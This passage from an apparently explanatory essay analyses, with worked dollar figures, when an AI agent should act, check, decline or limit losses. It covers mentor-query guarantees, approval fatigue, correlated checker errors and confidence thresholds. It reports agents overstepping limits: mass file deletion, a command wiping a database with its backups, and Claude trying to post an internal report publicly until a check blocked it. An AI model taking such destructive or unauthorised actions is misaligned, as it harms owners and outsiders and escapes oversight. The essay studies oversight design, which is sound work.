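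The table shows the implied share of steps in which the agent asks, with all the constants in the formula set to 1. Real shares could be higher or lower, but the pattern would be similar.

| Numbers needed to describe a situation | After 10,000 steps | After a million steps | After a trillion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 66% | 53% | 28% |
| 100 | 96% | 93% | 87% |

With 100 numbers, which is modest for a computer system, the agent would still be asking almost all the time after a trillion steps. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is "only barely sublinear" when n is large. They suggest giving the agent a set of recorded examples at the start, so it doesn't have to cover every region by asking.

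### Danger that looks familiar

The agent asks the mentor when a situation looks unfamiliar, so the worst case is a dangerous situation that looks like a safe one. The agent that deleted 48,000 files treated linked folders as ordinary ones. If its description of a folder includes the name, size and age but not whether the folder is linked, a linked folder and a spare copy can have the same description and so be at distance zero. The agent would then treat the mentor's permission to delete the spare copy as permission to delete the linked folder. No value of L makes local generalization true here, so the theorem doesn't apply.

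Plaut and colleagues respond to a similar worry with an example from medicine. Spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres on an X-ray usually carry almost the same risk of cancer. If the risk did jump at 3 millimetres, a better description would place the two spots far apart. The agent doesn't need to know that description, but it does need to measure distance under it perfectly. That would require a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and they describe building one as a major open problem.

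An agent can profit even if its detector misses some dangerous situations. Suppose, as in the earlier case, that the action fails 20 percent of the time in 1 percent of situations and 0.05 percent of the time in the rest. Leaving aside the cost of asking, an agent whose detector catches 90 percent of the dangerous situations earns about 3 dollars per action it takes. If the detector catches only half of them, the agent loses about 5 dollars per action. It breaks even when the detector catches about 75 percent. Measuring a detector's catch rate requires a collection of dangerous situations to test it on.

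Cohen and Hutter's agent has a related limitation. Their theorem defines an event by what the agent has observed so far and the action it is about to take. If nothing the agent has observed distinguishes a needed folder from a spare one, "deleting a needed folder" doesn't count as an event, so the agent can't treat it as unprecedented.

### When the mentor is wrong

These guarantees compare the agent with its mentor, so they don't ensure safety unless the mentor is safe. If one failure is fatal, a mentor who takes an action that fails 0.2 percent of the time has only a 0.2 percent chance of surviving 3,000 tries. Even the most reckless agent would then have a regret of at most 0.2 percentage points, so low regret would not show that the agent is safe. Plaut, Zhu and Russell say that high-stakes uses need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that where none exists it may be better to avoid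 the application.

Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem explicitly excludes disasters that the mentor causes. They also distinguish between a mentor who acts and one who watches and steps in. A person might never take a complicated series of actions that leads to disaster by accident, yet fail to recognise the danger when an agent proposes it.

Grigorev was in the second position when he let the command run. If the agent had asked him which servers he would delete himself, he might have looked at the list more closely. But if he had relied on the same outdated file, his answer would have been just as wrong, and the agent would have learned to repeat it.

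## When to act, check or decline, and how to limit the loss

Besides acting or declining, an agent can check first, for instance by asking a person, running a test or having a second program review the plan. It can also limit the harm a failure would do. Both make the agent much less sensitive to errors in its estimated failure rate.

### What a check is worth

Suppose a check costs c and catches a share d of the actions that would fail. The agent cancels the ones it catches. Without the check, failures cost qL per action on average, and with it they cost q(1 − d)L. The check therefore pays for itself when

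q × d × L > c.

This ignores false alarms, in which the check stops an action that would have succeeded.

In the running example, a check that catches 80 percent of failures is worth up to about 4 dollars at a failure rate of 0.05 percent and 16 dollars at 0.2 percent. The 16 dollars is relative to acting unchecked, which loses 10 dollars on average at that rate. An agent that knew the rate was 0.2 percent would decline rather than act unchecked, so it should pay at most about 6 dollars for the check.

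With a 2-dollar check, the expected value of the action is

(1 − q)G − q(1 − d)L − c = 8 − 2,008q dollars.

This reaches zero at a failure rate of about 0.4 percent, four times the break-even rate without the check.

| True failure rate | Act unchecked | Act after a 2-dollar check | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 9.00 dollars | 7.80 dollars | Act unchecked |
| 0.05% | 5.00 dollars | 7.00 dollars | Check |
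| 0.2% | −10.00 dollars | 3.98 dollars | Check |
| 0.5% | −40.00 dollars | −2.04 dollars | Decline |

The agent should act unchecked below about 0.025 percent, check between 0.025 and 0.4 percent, and decline above that. If it estimates 0.05 percent when the true rate is 0.2 percent, it still correctly checks, but it earns about 4 dollars instead of the 7 it expected.

An overconfident agent may skip the check, though, because at an estimated failure rate of 0.01 percent the check looks worth only 80 cents. Skipping it costs the agent about 14 dollars per action if the true rate is 0.2 percent, while checking would have cost only 1.20 dollars if the estimate was right. A fixed rule, such as checking every deletion, doesn't depend on the agent's estimate and is usually worth its cost for actions near the break-even rate.

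### False alarms

If the check also stops a share f of the actions that would have succeeded, the agent forgoes about f × G per action. A false-alarm rate of 10 percent therefore costs it about 1 dollar per action. At a failure rate of 0.05 percent, the 2-dollar check remains worthwhile until it stops about 20 percent of the good actions. The agent can accept many false alarms on near-certain, small-gain actions because each one forgoes only a small gain.

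But someone may have to investigate the alarms. Suppose the check catches 80 percent of failures and wrongly stops 5 percent of good actions. If 0.05 percent of actions fail, the check raises about 125 false alarms for every real one. A person who investigates them will nearly always find nothing wrong, and may stop looking carefully.

### People who approve by habit

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked for the user's approval before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of these requests. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because an attentive reviewer would approve even more if almost all the requests were harmless.

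An experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. During a coding session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands, and it has since replaced the requests by default on individual and team plans.

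In the running example, at a failure rate of 0.05 percent, a reviewer who catches 13.6 percent of failures is worth about 68 cents per action. One who catches 5 percent is worth 25 cents, and the automated check would be worth about 4.45 dollars. At a failure rate of 0.2 percent, even a free review by the typical tester would reduce the average loss only from 10 dollars to about 7.30 dollars.

Anthropic sells the product and wants people to leave it running for longer, so it has an interest in this result. The testers may also have been less careful than usual because they were working in a test environment, with none of their own files at risk. But that doesn't easily explain the drop during a session, since the environment was the same throughout.

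People also turn off checks that interrupt them too often. According to Anthropic, 62 percent of users have at some point bypassed permission requests or told the program to stop asking about shell commands. Users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval, perhaps because plans come up less often and are easier to judge. Some of those users must simply have preferred another approach, so the figure doesn't measure how well people spot danger. But it suggests saving people's attention for a few large decisions. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

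### Checks that share the agent's mistake

In the formula, d is the share of this particular agent's failures that the check catches. A check can do well on planted errors and still miss the agent's own, especially if the check and the agent rely on the same false information.

In Anthropic's experiment, for example, the automated check's errors overlapped with the testers'. The check missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only 6 of those, or about 5 percent. If the two sets of errors had been unrelated, the testers would have refused about 16. Requiring both to approve a command would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands caught only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

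Language models that review one another have a similar problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, particularly if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested whether language models could correct a cheaper program that grades answers. The models repeated nearly all of the program's confident errors, even when set to reason at length, so passing cases on to them gained little.

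Suppose the agent adds a second 2-dollar check that would also catch 80 percent of failures on its own. At a failure rate of 0.2 percent, the second check is worth about 3.20 dollars if its errors are independent of the first one's. If it catches only 10 percent of the failures the first one misses, it is worth 40 cents.

Agreement between checks can hide this problem. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) notes that methods for estimating errors without known answers typically assume that models err independently, and they fail when models share errors.

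A check is more likely to help if it uses information that the original decision didn't. Anthropic's check now tests for unsaved changes to a program before a command that could discard them runs. In Grigorev's case, rereading the old file would only have confirmed the mistake, while checking which servers were handling live traffic would probably have revealed it.

### Making the loss smaller

A working backup may make the check unnecessary. Suppose the agent copies the folder before deleting it, so a failure costs 90 dollars in disruption instead of 9,990. The break-even failure rate rises from 0.1 percent to 10/(10 + 90), or 10 percent. If the agent estimates a failure rate of 0.05 percent but the true rate is 0.2 percent, it earns an average of 9.80 dollars instead of the 9.95 it expected, before paying for the backup. The misjudgement costs an average of 15 cents, compared with 15 dollars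 without a backup.

The backup is worth q × 9,900 dollars, or about 5 dollars at a failure rate of 0.05 percent and 20 dollars at 0.2 percent. It can't cost too much, because the folder is being deleted to save on storage. If the 10 dollars saved is the price of a year's storage, keeping a copy for one month costs about 83 cents, and the break-even failure rate is still about 9.2 percent. With the backup in place, a check that catches 80 percent of failures is worth only about 4 cents at a failure rate of 0.05 percent.

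These figures assume that the backup always works. The table shows the effect of failed restores, ignoring the cost of the backup.

| Chance that the restore fails | Average loss from a failed action | Break-even failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90 dollars | 10% |
| 1% | 189 dollars | 5.0% |
| 5% | 585 dollars | 1.7% |
| 50% | 5,040 dollars | 0.2% |
| 100% | 9,990 dollars | 0.1% |

An untested backup therefore replaces one unknown failure rate with another. But the backup's failure rate is easier to measure, because practising a restore does no harm. By the rule of three, about 300 successful restores in a row rule out a failure rate above 1 percent. About 3,000 successful deletions in a row would be needed to rule out a deletion failure rate above 0.1 percent, and each attempt would risk the full loss.

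Practice restores are misleading if the action can also destroy the backup. The command that deleted Grigorev's database also deleted its automatic backups, so it wouldn't have helped if they had passed every test. A copy is safer in an account that the agent can't change. It also has to last until someone notices the failure, and a month may be too short for a folder that people open once a year.

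An agent can also limit the loss by deleting a few files and waiting before it deletes the rest, or by working in a sandbox, an isolated environment where its tools can't reach anything important. But according to Anthropic, a sandbox needs a lot of maintenance because someone has to configure it for each new capability.

Backups can't undo harm that has already reached other people. In one case at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. An automated check blocked the attempt. If the report had been published, a backup would not have helped, because outsiders could not be made to forget what they had read.

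Shifting a loss onto someone else can look like reducing it. Suppose an action earns the agent's owner 10 dollars if it succeeds, but costs the owner 90 dollars and the owner's customers 9,900 if it fails. The break-even failure rate is 10 percent if the owner counts only its own loss, but still 0.1 percent if it counts everyone's.

### Confidence thresholds

An agent that states its confidence can apply the break-even rule directly. It should act only if the stated chance of success is above L/(G + L), which is 99.9 percent in the running example. This works if the agent follows the rule and its confidence is accurate near the threshold.

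*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the task itself to get language models to follow the rule. Under the scoring rule described earlier, the penalty for a threshold t is t/(1 − t) points, or 999 in the running example. The threshold could be somewhat arbitrary, because a good model would adjust to whichever one the instructions state.

A model that isn't told the confidence threshold for answering may use a very low one. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) estimates that Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, answers a question unless its confidence is below about 39 percent. That threshold would be sensible if a wrong answer lost only about 0.63 times what a right one gained.

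In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on an equivalent version of the proposal, which gives t points for declining and nothing for a wrong answer. The models declined more often as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75 and 90 percent, all four scored worse than a model that always declined, according to Moon (2026) in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*.

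Moon then tested 12 versions of four small open models. At a stated threshold of 75 percent, telling the models to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of questions they declined from 20 to 91 percent. With that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 50 to 90 percent changed the share by less than one percentage point. Frequent declining may therefore be a response to the prompt's wording rather than to the stakes.

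Work by He and colleagues shows that training can make a model respond to the threshold, and explains why an earlier attempt failed. During training, a model answers the same question several times, and a common method rescales the rewards within each group of answers to a standard spread, which removes the information about the stakes. If seven of eight answers are right and one is wrong, the wrong one gets a rescaled score of about −2.65 whether the stated penalty is 1 point or 999.

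Leaving out the rescaling solved this problem, but it meant that a few very large penalties could dominate the training. He and colleagues therefore gradually shrank all the rewards at high targets. In a separate test on competition mathematics, their model also responded to targets up to 95 percent, although it had been trained only on targets up to 90 percent. At a target of 99.9 percent, the fully shrunken rewards would be 0.001 for a right answer and −0.999 for a wrong one, which might mostly teach a model to decline.

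### Setting the threshold from outside

A simpler solution is to have ordinary software compare the model's confidence with the threshold. The stakes then always affect the decision, but the model's confidence still has to be accurate.

Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, audited two typed decision models, Laya and Jev, which choose among options supplied by other software and return a probability for each. The main test used everyday requests to a voice assistant. When the probability of the best option was above a threshold, the software acted on it, and otherwise it sent the request to a person. If a wrong action is 100 times as bad as a referral, the theoretical threshold is 1 − 1/100, or 99 percent.

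Brom and Weigang compared the theoretical threshold with the one that had the lowest cost on 1,000 past requests. For a version of Laya trained on similar requests, the fitted threshold cost 0.90 per item on 1,000 new requests and the theoretical one cost 0.59. Sending everything to a person would have cost 1 per item, so the fitted threshold saved very little. They had chosen it from a handful of errors, as anyone setting a threshold for rare failures must unless the record is very long. The comparison also depends on few errors and is therefore uncertain, since the difference of 0.31 per item equals the cost of about three errors in 1,000 requests.

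The theoretical threshold works only when confidence is calibrated. For a version of Laya without the extra training, using the threshold cost 3.04 per item before recalibration and 1.28 after. Sending every item to a person would have cost less in both cases.

Jev's confidence was well calibrated overall, but it rounds probabilities to two decimals, which is too coarse for the running example. In Portuguese, it gave 728 answers a probability of 1.00, and 4 of them were wrong. At that failure rate, about 0.55 percent, acting on those answers in the running example would lose about 45 dollars per answer on average.

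One can also choose a threshold by requiring strong evidence that the accepted answers are accurate enough. Under one such rule, a threshold for 99 percent accuracy needs at least 298 accepted test answers without an error. The same rule gives 2,994 for 99.9 percent, close to the 3,000 from the rule of three. The test answers must also resemble the ones the agent will handle later. Brom and Weigang set Jev's threshold in English to ensure 95 percent accuracy, but the threshold reliably achieved that accuracy in only 8 of 51 other locales.

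A small number of labelled examples from the setting where a program will work can help correct its confidence. Li and colleagues did this for neural networks in *Operational Calibration*. In some difficult tasks, the correction eliminated between 71 and 97 percent of the errors made with more than 90 percent confidence. But that 90 percent threshold is far below the 99.9 percent confidence needed in the running example.

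### When declining costs more

Declining too often misses gains. In one of Moon's tests, the threshold was 50 percent, so a right answer was worth half a point more than declining and a wrong answer half a point less. Instructed to answer or abstain, the models chose to answer 7 percent of the questions and gained 0.025 points per question over always declining. Applying an outside threshold to their recalibrated confidence raised the share answered to 46 percent and the gain to 0.092 points. This led to more mistakes, but the extra right answers outweighed them.

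The advantage depended on having suitable data for recalibration. When Moon recalibrated on one set of trivia questions and tested on another, the outside threshold sometimes did worse than the models' own decisions. In one such test, at a threshold of 75 percent, it did worse than always declining.

In the running example, an agent that declines 2,000 actions with a failure rate of 0.05 percent avoids one failure on average but gives up 10,000 dollars in net gains. Declining a single action gives up only 5 dollars, so wrongly declining usually loses less than wrongly acting. This changes if doing nothing is dangerous, as with the security update discussed earlier.

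Suppose the folder is on a disk that is almost full. If nobody frees up space tonight, the company's database has a 2 percent chance of stopping, which would cost 5,000 dollars. Declining therefore loses 100 dollars on average. Deleting the folder frees up enough space and saves 10 dollars of storage, but has a 0.2 percent chance of causing 9,990 dollars of damage.

An agent that applies the 99.9 percent threshold will decline, because the deletion succeeds only 99.8 percent of the time. But declining costs 100 dollars, while the deletion loses 10 dollars on average. The agent wrongly treats inaction as free. Compared with not acting, a successful deletion gains 110 dollars and a failed one loses 9,890, so the break-even failure rate is 1.1 percent and the correct threshold is 98.9 percent.

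| Choice | Average result |
|---|---|
| Decline | −100 dollars |
| Delete without a check | −10 dollars |
| Delete after a 2-dollar check that catches 80% of failures | about 4 dollars |
| Delete, but keep a working copy elsewhere for a month | about 9 dollars |

Each false alarm also costs 110 dollars in this case instead of 10. If the check wrongly stopped more than about 13 percent of good deletions, the agent would do better to delete without checking. A check by someone who won't reply until morning is no better than declining, since the disk could fill up overnight. Making the copy avoids both problems if another disk has room for it.
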